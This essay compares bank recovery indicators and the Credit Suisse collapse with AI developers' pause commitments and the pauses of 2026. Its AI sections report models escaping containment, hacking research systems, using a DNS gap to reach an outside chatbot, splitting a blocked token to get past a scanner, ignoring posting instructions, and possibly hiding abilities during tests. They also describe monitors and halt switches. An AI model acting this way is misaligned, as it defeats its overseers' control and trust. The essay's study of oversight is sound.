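By autumn 2026 the Swiss parliament was debating how much capital UBS should hold against its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a Swiss bank values a foreign subsidiary at CHF 10 billion and has financed it with CHF 6 billion of its own core capital and CHF 4 billion of debt. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the bank has to cover the other CHF 4 billion with capital that protects the rest of its business. If core capital backed 90% of the subsidiary's value, the bank would have to cover only CHF 1 billion this way. It could then sell a troubled subsidiary cheaply, or lose it altogether, without endangering the Swiss parent.

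The government proposed 100% backing. In August a committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, recommended a softer rule (Kleinschmidt, *Bundesrats-Plan «zu hart»*, 2026). On 23 September the full chamber voted 29 to 16 for 90%, which a strong minority had proposed (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). UBS estimated that the 90% rule would add about $16 billion to the core capital its main bank needs (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026).

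A committee of the larger chamber, the National Council, narrowly backed the same figure on 24 November (Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026)). The full National Council does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

The proposal fits Tarullo's advice to make UBS more resilient, and it would make selling a foreign subsidiary a more realistic recovery measure. It would do less to stop customers from leaving, which brought down Credit Suisse even though the bank met its capital requirements until the end. Tarullo made the same point about capital rules in general. Reported capital reflects past losses and income, while customers leave because of what they expect to happen next.

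### What an unused plan is worth

Zhang and Gould are right that the Swiss authorities did not carry out the plan they had prepared. But the case is weaker evidence for a general rule than it first appears. Credit Suisse is the only global bank to have failed with a finished resolution plan in place. The authorities also had a large domestic competitor able to buy the bank within days, an alternative that will often be missing.

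Much of the preparation was useful in the takeover. The draft law on public funding became the basis for the emergency loans. The FSB found that earlier work on the bank's legal structure, its reporting on cash and valuation, and its operational continuity also helped. Foreign authorities already knew the bank's condition and had heard about the possible merger. The AT1 bonds absorbed losses, as they are meant to in a crisis. The FDIC's templates for bridge banks had proved useful in the same way.

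Angehrn argued that planning had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier. The evidence supports this. FINMA had a drafted order, two valuations and the backing of foreign authorities, so it could let the merger talks run until Sunday without facing a disorderly bankruptcy if they failed. The Bank of England had a similar fallback for Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary that month.

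It is harder to show that the plan improved the terms of the deal. In principle, it should have strengthened the officials' position. Credit Suisse's shareholders would have received nothing in a resolution, so their board had good reason to accept CHF 3 billion. But the plan would have strengthened the officials' position with UBS only if UBS believed they would use it. If UBS's managers could tell that officials badly wanted to avoid a bail-in, they could hold out for better terms, and UBS did obtain a loss guarantee, very large credit lines and a merger without a shareholder vote. The officials might have got even worse terms without a fallback, but there is no way to test this.

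The same problem affects investors, because resolution plans are supposed to convince bondholders that they will bear losses. In March 2023 the holders of CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds kept their claims in full. Several people told the expert group that some foreign authorities had become less confident that Switzerland would carry out a planned resolution of UBS. Preparation had made the officials more capable, but their commitment to using such plans was less believable after they set this one aside. Zhang's criticism is strongest here, because more drafting cannot restore that confidence.

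UBS would be a harder test if it failed, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. A foreign buyer would need its own government's approval and might meet political resistance in Switzerland. If no such buyer came forward, officials would have to choose between a state rescue and the prepared resolution, which could draw on UBS's bail-in debt (about CHF 100 billion in 2023). Tarullo thought they might well find a rescue the least bad option.

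## Recovery indicators: thresholds that oblige a bank to decide

Credit Suisse also had a recovery plan, which its managers could have used long before Swiss officials had to choose between a bail-in and a takeover. Recovery indicators, the banking counterpart of an AI developer's pause threshold, are supposed to make managers turn to such a plan early enough for it to help. When a bank breaches an indicator's threshold, its managers must decide whether to act and tell the supervisor what they decided, but they need not carry out any particular measure. Supervisors have often found the thresholds too low, and Credit Suisse's managers resisted some measures even when the bank was plainly in trouble.

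### What banks have to measure

In the European Union, Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) governs recovery indicators. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision, sets out the details in its *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021). These guidelines replaced a 2015 version and have applied since February 2022.

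| Category | Minimum list of indicators |
|---|---|
| Capital | Core capital ratio, total capital ratio, leverage ratio, loss-absorbing capacity |
| Liquidity | Liquidity coverage ratio, stable funding ratio, assets the central bank would accept as collateral, overall liquidity position |
| Profitability | Return on assets or equity, large operational losses |
| Asset quality | Growth in bad loans, share of bad loans covered by provisions |
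| Market | Rating downgrade or warning of one, cost of insuring the bank's debt, share price |
| Economy | Changes in GDP, cost of insuring government debt |

The first four categories are compulsory. A bank may omit the market and economic categories, or replace an individual indicator, if it convinces its supervisor that they are not relevant to its business. The framework must also include some qualitative and some forward-looking indicators.

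Capital ratios tend to give late warnings, and raising new capital takes time. The EBA therefore recommends using projections of future capital as well. Market prices can react sooner because they reflect what investors expect, though they can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the bank.

### Setting the thresholds

Regulators require a liquidity coverage ratio of at least 100%, so a bank must set its threshold above that. Capital thresholds should normally be higher than the legal minimum plus the capital buffers, which are extra capital a bank can use up in bad times. Setting thresholds this high gives managers time to act before supervisors can intervene and the market loses confidence.

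How much higher depends on what the bank could do in a crisis. A bank needs an earlier warning if it has few recovery options or if its options are slow, such as selling a subsidiary when the sale needs approval from several countries. Some options also lose value as a crisis deepens. A bank close to its minimum capital will find it harder to sell new shares. If a bank's position could worsen very quickly, it should consider tracking how fast a measure is changing as well as its level.

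The guidelines also call for a "traffic light approach", in which an early-warning level alerts the board that the bank may soon reach the threshold.

In a general crisis, authorities sometimes relax capital and liquidity requirements, as they did during the pandemic. A few respondents to the EBA's consultation wanted the recovery indicator thresholds to fall as well. The EBA decided against an automatic reduction, because the relief is temporary and lower thresholds would delay the warning when a quick response matters most. A bank can still lower a threshold if it has good reasons and its supervisor agrees.

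### From a breach to a decision

After a breach, the guidelines require the following steps:

1. The bank detects the breach through its regular monitoring.
2. Within one business day of the breach, it alerts its management body, meaning the people who direct and oversee the bank.
3. Within one further business day, it notifies the supervisor.
4. The management body analyses the circumstances, decides whether to take recovery measures, and promptly reports its decision.
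5. If it decides to act, it gives the supervisor a list of feasible options and a timetable for repairing the breach. If it decides not to act, it explains why and, where appropriate, how the indicator will recover without such measures.
6. The supervisor checks that the right people discussed the breach in time and that their reasoning is sound. It can ask for the full set of indicators every month, or more often in a crisis.

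The 2015 guidelines set no deadlines for the alert or the notice, and the EBA was concerned that some banks might wait too long before telling their supervisor. The decision itself still has no common deadline, although each bank's plan must include a time limit. Under the directive, managers may also take recovery measures before any breach. They must notify the supervisor of their decision without delay, even if they decide not to act.

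### An invented bank under pressure

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the net amount it would have to pay out during 30 days of stress:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets / expected net outflows over 30 days

Suppose a bank has €42 billion of liquid assets and expects outflows of €30 billion under stress, a ratio of 140%. Its early-warning level is 125% and its threshold is 115%. Customers then start withdrawing €5 billion a week, which the bank pays out of its liquid assets. The expected outflows already included 40% of these deposits, so each €5 billion withdrawn also reduces expected outflows by €2 billion.

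| End of week | Liquid assets (€ billion) | Expected outflows (€ billion) | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 30 | 140% | Normal |
| 1 | 37 | 28 | 132% | Normal |
| 2 | 32 | 26 | 123% | Early warning |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 112.5% | Threshold breached |
| 4, if the bank does nothing | 22 | 22 | 100% | At the legal minimum |

At the end of week 2 the bank's staff warn the board and begin preparing ways to raise cash. The ratio breaches the threshold on the Friday of week 3. The board must hear of it by the end of Monday, and the supervisor by the end of Tuesday.

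On Wednesday the board decides to raise €4 billion by issuing long-term bonds secured on mortgages. The bond issue brings liquid assets to €31 billion and the ratio to 129%. If customers withdraw another €5 billion that week, the ratio falls to 118%, instead of the 100% it would have reached without the bonds.

The board could also reasonably decide not to act, for example if the withdrawals came from seasonal businesses that take out cash every autumn and return it after Christmas. If €10 billion were due back soon, the ratio would recover to 132% without any recovery measure. The board would have to explain its decision to the supervisor, which could then check whether the money came back.

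The procedure works much less well in a fast run. If customers withdrew €5 billion a day, the bank would breach its threshold on the third day and reach the legal minimum on the fourth. It would have until the end of the fifth day to notify the supervisor, by which time the ratio would be 85%. Withdrawals can accelerate sharply within days. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), customers withdrew CHF 1.6 billion from Credit Suisse on Monday 13 March 2023 and CHF 17.1 billion that Thursday. FINMA was already in close contact with the bank, so it would have learned little from a formal notice.

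### Why a breach does not trigger a remedy

The EBA leaves the decision to the bank mainly because an indicator can give a false alarm. The bank in the example would take on expensive long-term funding it did not need if a rule forced it to issue bonds whenever seasonal customers withdrew their cash. The best measure also depends on the cause of the trouble, and the guidelines let managers choose one outside the plan.

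The EBA also wants banks to be able to use their capital buffers when they need to. When some respondents to the consultation objected to setting thresholds above the buffers, the EBA replied that a breach only requires the bank to consider whether using its buffer is justified. This makes an early threshold easier to accept, because a false alarm takes some management time and a report to the supervisor but doesn't force the bank to sell a business.

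The drawback is that managers can use their discretion to wait, and shareholders may want them to. *Stärkung der Recovery-Fähigkeit von Schweizer Banken* (Lengwiler, Rishabh and Watter, 2026) explains that when a bank is short of capital, much of the benefit of new money goes to its creditors, whose claims become safer. Shareholders therefore have little reason to press the board to raise capital early. Having to give the supervisor reasons makes delay more awkward for the board, but the bank still makes the final decision.

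### Thresholds that were too low

The EBA revised its guidelines after surveying supervisors in 2020 about how indicators had performed in the pandemic and in earlier crises at individual banks. It concluded that banks often breached their indicators too late and set capital and liquidity thresholds too close to the legal requirements. Some frameworks had no forward-looking indicators. The EBA does not say how many banks had these faults.

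The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Technical Note on Financial Safety Net and Crisis Management Arrangements* (2025) describes a more extreme case in Switzerland, where some large banks' earlier plans set the "orange" early-warning trigger at less than half the bank's current core capital ratio. A bank with a ratio of 14% would get its first warning only after the ratio had fallen below 7%. The IMF considered such a plan of little use because by then it would be too late to carry out credible recovery measures.

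After Credit Suisse failed, FINMA asked the systemically important banks to reset their triggers. In August 2025, it reported that the three domestic banks had made progress on their thresholds and scenarios, and it approved their plans (FINMA 2025). It also approved UBS's plan, in the first formal assessment since its merger with Credit Suisse, according to FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*. These approvals are only modest evidence that the new thresholds will work, because FINMA had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan in 2022.

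The IMF also found weaknesses in the Swiss law on recovery plans. The rules are in an ordinance rather than an act of parliament and give little detail on what a plan must contain. FINMA told the IMF that this had limited its ability to make banks improve their plans each year.

### Credit Suisse did not activate its plan

The IMF states that Credit Suisse never formally activated its recovery plan. Neither the IMF nor FINMA's account of the plan mentions a breach of the bank's indicators, and Lengwiler and colleagues note that the basic parameters of such plans are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the thresholds were too low to be breached or whether managers considered a breach and decided against using the plan.

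Rating agencies downgraded the bank in May, August and November 2022, and by the middle of that year its market prices were increasingly diverging from those of its competitors. The EU's minimum list of indicators includes both rating downgrades and market prices. The group's core capital ratio, by contrast, fell only from 14.4% to 13.5% in the first half of 2022.

Customers withdrew CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of 2022, more than a third of the bank's deposits. The group still met its liquidity requirements, but some of its legal entities fell below theirs. Indicators for those entities, set above the legal minimum, would have warned the bank. FINMA had already criticised the recovery plan for describing the effects of its measures only at group level.

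FINMA could tell without an indicator that Credit Suisse was in difficulty. It told the board in April 2022 to prepare emergency measures, and in July it judged the bank's proposals insufficient. FINMA reports that the bank began preparing and carrying out individual measures only after several requests, whereas the IMF writes that the bank carried out some of the measures on its own initiative. FINMA has a reason to emphasise its own pressure, but by both accounts the bank acted on only part of the plan.

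Credit Suisse cut costs, raised CHF 4 billion of new capital, and sold parts of its investment bank. The prices it could get were far below those in the plan, and it could not find buyers for some other assets quickly enough. Its managers refused to sell parts of the wealth management business or list part of the Swiss bank on the stock exchange, because this would have changed their core strategy. In October 2022 they also decided against emergency borrowing from the central bank, fearing it would alarm customers.

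Better thresholds might have started these discussions earlier, when prices were higher and the bank had more time. But they would not have made the managers willing to sell businesses they wanted to keep. FINMA did not order the bank to carry out the plan. The IMF cites reports that this was partly because FINMA lacked a sound legal basis and partly because it believed the bank was already doing everything it could.

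One measure outside the recovery plan did help. Under pressure from FINMA, Credit Suisse prepared the documents that a buyer of the whole group would need, and by March 2023 it had fixed the gaps FINMA had found in them. FINMA thinks UBS could hardly have examined the bank in time without these documents.

### Bonds with an automatic trigger

Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had an automatic trigger. In a typical AT1 bond, if core capital falls below 7% of risk-weighted assets, the contract requires the bank to write the bond off or convert it into shares. This trigger requires no decision, so reluctant managers cannot delay it. AT1 bonds also have a discretionary trigger, which applies when the supervisor declares the bank non-viable or the bank needs state support.

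The automatic trigger played no part in Credit Suisse's failure. At the end of 2022, the bank's core capital ratio was still about twice the 7% level that would have set off the trigger, and the bank ran out of cash long before its capital fell that far. Its AT1 bonds absorbed losses only because FINMA ordered the write-off after the state had stepped in.

Lengwiler and colleagues argue that a 7% trigger generally comes too late, because it is far below the capital that systemically important banks must hold, and a bank may never reach it even under extreme stress. They propose that banks offer AT1 holders a voluntary exchange into shares well before the ratio falls that far, and say in advance when they would make the offer. UBS commissioned their article, and Watter represents the bank in the court case over the written-off bonds. UBS would also benefit if the proposal persuaded lawmakers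 to let it use AT1 bonds to back its foreign subsidiaries. Still, the figures for Credit Suisse support their criticism of the trigger.

A higher capital trigger would act sooner, but it would still miss a run on a bank whose reported capital looks sound. A trigger based on market prices would react faster. Lengwiler and colleagues want supervisors to consider market signals but warn against an automatic response, because expectations could then reinforce themselves. If investors thought a falling price was about to trigger a conversion that would hurt them, they would sell, and their selling could cause the conversion.

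EU banks also face a more limited automatic rule, which applies when a bank's capital falls into its buffers. The law then restricts the bank's dividends, bonuses and AT1 interest payments, and the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital. These automatic limits are easier to justify than a forced sale, because the bank keeps its money and can resume the payments once its capital recovers. The EBA nevertheless wants recovery indicators set to alert the bank earlier, while its managers can still choose freely among measures.

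## AI developers' pause commitments and the pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training stronger models if it could not keep them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar rule and paused part of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In November Anthropic delayed a training run, although no published threshold required it to. So developers do sometimes stop work for weeks for safety reasons. But each company decided for itself whether to stop, how much work to stop and when to resume, whereas a bank that breaches a recovery indicator has to explain its decision to a supervisor.

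### What the safety frameworks promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic became able to train a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level, the policy required it to pause training or delay release. This was a full pause threshold because the policy set both the condition and the consequence in advance.

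Anthropic rolled the commitment back in the February 2026 version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company whose rivals are only months behind, but it is weaker against a short pause to fix a known fault. Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise, so the argument does not by itself explain why the company changed its mind.

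In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. This condition for stopping depends on what the company's leaders believe, so outsiders cannot observe whether it has been met.

Amodei also wants a law that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would impose on every developer roughly the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic's support for it is consistent with dropping the commitment, since a law that binds everyone gives no advantage to developers who would have ignored a voluntary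 pause.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, grades dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), it committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the highest grade, "Critical", to allow time for further safeguards. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU law. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so a pause in training still depends mainly on the older policy.

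Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols. "Additional protocols" could cover so many measures that it would be hard to show the company had broken the commitment.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, with scores from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold for pausing development. Like the early reviews of living wills, the scores assess written documents, and they cannot show which companies would actually pause.

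### OpenAI's partial pause in August

Two events prompted OpenAI's first pause in training. The first was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

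The second was a test result for Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released and that had played no part in the break-in. In a statement quoted on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level. Fortune wrote that the company had determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* more cautiously cited preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. If OpenAI's version is right, it acted before it was certain, as a company should when it gets an early warning.

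On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet.

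Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Some of the research jobs had already resumed under tighter controls, according to TechSpot, but many of those involving Astra had to wait until they met new requirements for network isolation, reduced access rights, security logs and simulated attacks.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its defences and test them with its own attacks. It also extended its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which check for problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported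 that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan.

The August pause is some evidence that a written threshold can influence a company's behaviour. OpenAI had named the Critical level in advance, found that a model might have reached it, and stopped some profitable work. But on Fortune's reading, the policy required OpenAI to pause the model's development, and it paused only selected parts of its work. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. By 11 September it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. A bank in the same position would have had to tell its supervisor whether the measure had recovered or the bank had changed the threshold.

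In the same month, Anthropic argued that it did not need such a pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this argument and noted that neither company was stopping. But Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had escaped the test environment in three of the more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs it reviewed. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

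### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was searching for information in a closed training environment. It used the search tool it had been given, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot outside the environment.

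According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and intervened. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but the model had attempted the escape even though its training had already penalised this kind of escape.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with other internal work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. OpenAI announced the pause publicly on 25 September.

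OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Early reports had connected it with the unexpected behaviour of OpenAI's agents on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that behaviour.

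OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a standard that only OpenAI could apply. It blocked the escape route at two points and abandoned the affected training run, planning to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. Abandoning the run is a more convincing sign of caution than the length of the pause, because the company gave up work it had already paid for.

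During the pause, OpenAI argued for a stricter rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

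### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models in an environment without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

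For other problems, staff can use a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the practice runs used in training, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models' output stops too. This automatic stop is valuable because emergency controls can fail when they are needed. TechSpot's headline on the September escape reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

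The 35 seconds are only the last part of the response. In September, the alarm took up to 15 minutes to sound and another three to reach a person, who then had to decide what to do. A faster switch would therefore shorten the response very little. Better detection, or a decision made in advance, would save more time.

The automatic stop removes the need for a decision, as the automatic trigger in an AT1 bond does. Automation makes more sense here than in forcing a bank to sell a business, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time and staff can restart the job. A false alarm that stopped a company's entire research programme for months would be more disruptive and harder to reverse, so developers will probably keep making that decision case by case.

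### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

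No incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay of its next AI model. Amodei explained that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic intends to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

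Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Other research and development continues.

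Outsiders found it difficult to tell how much Anthropic was giving up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a chief executive who lied in such a public statement would risk being exposed by employees. That risk offers some protection, but an independent check would be better. Since September Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent and described this access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

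Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it points to a difference from banking. Credit Suisse avoided emergency borrowing for fear of alarming customers, but a developer that announces a pause has no depositors who can withdraw their money the next day, so it has less reason to hide the decision.

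### How much time a pause buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much shorter delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median at two to three days but noted that the model probably underestimated the delay slightly.

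Both can be right. If a company leads its rival by three months, delaying a product by six weeks uses up half the lead. But researchers keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed. The run that starts in January can use techniques that did not exist in November and may produce a better model than the original run would have, so the company recovers much of the lost time.

The waiting period should have a larger effect because it restricts research itself, but only if the company keeps applying it. Lifland's estimates were:

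| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposed the longer wait as a legal requirement for all frontier developers. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. All these figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stressed that the range of possible outcomes is wide.

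Some critics consider delays of this size almost pointless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the situation to driving through thick fog near a cliff, where the driver ought to stop but Amodei proposes slowing down a little. This criticism is fair if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI, but weaker if the aim is to fix something specific, such as the security of model weights, before training a model worth stealing. In that case, one should judge the delay by whether Anthropic finished the fix.

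### A pause threshold beside a recovery indicator

The three pauses of 2026 can be compared with the procedure that an EU bank must follow after breaching a recovery indicator.

| | EU bank | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | For example, a liquidity ratio | Results of hacking tests | An escape detected by monitoring | Security and alignment, as judged by the company |
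| Level | A number set in advance | "Critical", defined in the company's policy | The escape itself | A "higher standard" than before |
| Notice | To the supervisor within two business days | To the White House, voluntarily, then to the public | To the public after five days | To the public in the month training was due to start |
| Deadline | A time limit for the decision, set in the bank's plan | None published | None published | Review in January |
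| Recorded decision | Reasons to the supervisor, even if the bank does nothing | Public statement | Public incident report | Essay by the chief executive |

The older AI promises were stricter on paper than the banking rule, because Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop, not just to decide whether to stop. That strictness may have made the promise harder to keep. A false alarm does little harm to a bank, but it would do serious harm to a developer that has promised to stop training. The developer therefore has good reason to set the threshold high, describe it vaguely, or remove it when a model gets close.

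The AI policies are weakest on what happens when a company reaches a threshold and continues. The public knows about the pauses of 2026 because the companies announced them. If another developer's model had reached a similar level and its managers had decided to continue, there might be no public record of the decision, whereas a bank's supervisor would at least learn of a comparable decision at the bank.

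Another gap is who controls the threshold. A bank needs its supervisor's agreement to lower one, but Anthropic removed its pause commitment by revising its own policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month that it had to apply it. There may have been good reasons for both revisions. OpenAI had written much of its text in 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. But others can't rely on a threshold that a company can change as it gets close.

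Suppose a developer adopts the banking procedure and counts how often its models try to get past their containment during training. It sets an early warning at one attempt in 10,000 runs and a threshold at one in 2,000. In one week, monitors find 30 attempts in 50,000 runs, or about one in 1,700, which is above the threshold. The developer must tell its board within one business day and an outside evaluator by the end of the next. Within a week, the board must decide whether to pause the run, restrict the models' access to tools, or continue. If it continues, it gives the evaluator its reasons and a date by which it expects the rate to fall.

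The board might still make a bad decision under this procedure, but the evaluator would know about it in time to object. The developer could also set the threshold low, because reaching it would not force the company to stop.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed something stricter. Before using a new version of a model internally, the developer would file a digital fingerprint of its weights with an auditor and then test it for a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually up to 90. The auditor could grant an exception only for a named version needed to respond to an emergency. Bank deadlines limit how long managers may take to decide. This one would set a minimum time before they could go ahead, which suits a business where the main temptation is to move too fast. The wait would not stop training, because a rule that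 did might encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

### When the tests miss the danger

A developer's threshold depends on evaluations, much as a bank's indicator depends on accounts, which the bank can get wrong, as Citigroup did. Evaluations have an extra weakness because a model that recognises a test may hide an ability or avoid behaviour that it would show in ordinary use. A good result could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

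Tests can miss problems even without concealment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, before those in August and September. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for a very long time, and the model began to do things that existing evaluations had not picked up. In one case it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and published the results on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later.

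OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, turned these incidents into new tests, and retrained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

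This was a smaller step than the later pauses, since it affected only the internal use of a single model. But it had the clearest test for ending a pause, because OpenAI checked whether the new safeguards would have caught the behaviour that led to the pause. The case also suggests that developers should not rely only on thresholds measured before a model is in use. Reports of actual misbehaviour, like the alarm in September, are more difficult to dismiss, although they are also less predictable.

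### Pausing together

OpenAI has said that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). If rivals paused at the same time, each would keep its position. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). By then, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

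A joint pause needs a measure that every company can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each actual next word)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

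Perplexity is a number, so it is less open to interpretation than "Critical". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a limit would do some good but preferred other methods, partly because a developer could cheat by, for example, training a model never to use the letter "z". The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit, but it could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledged other difficulties, including that perplexity does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Credit Suisse's capital ratio was a similarly incomplete measure of the bank's health.

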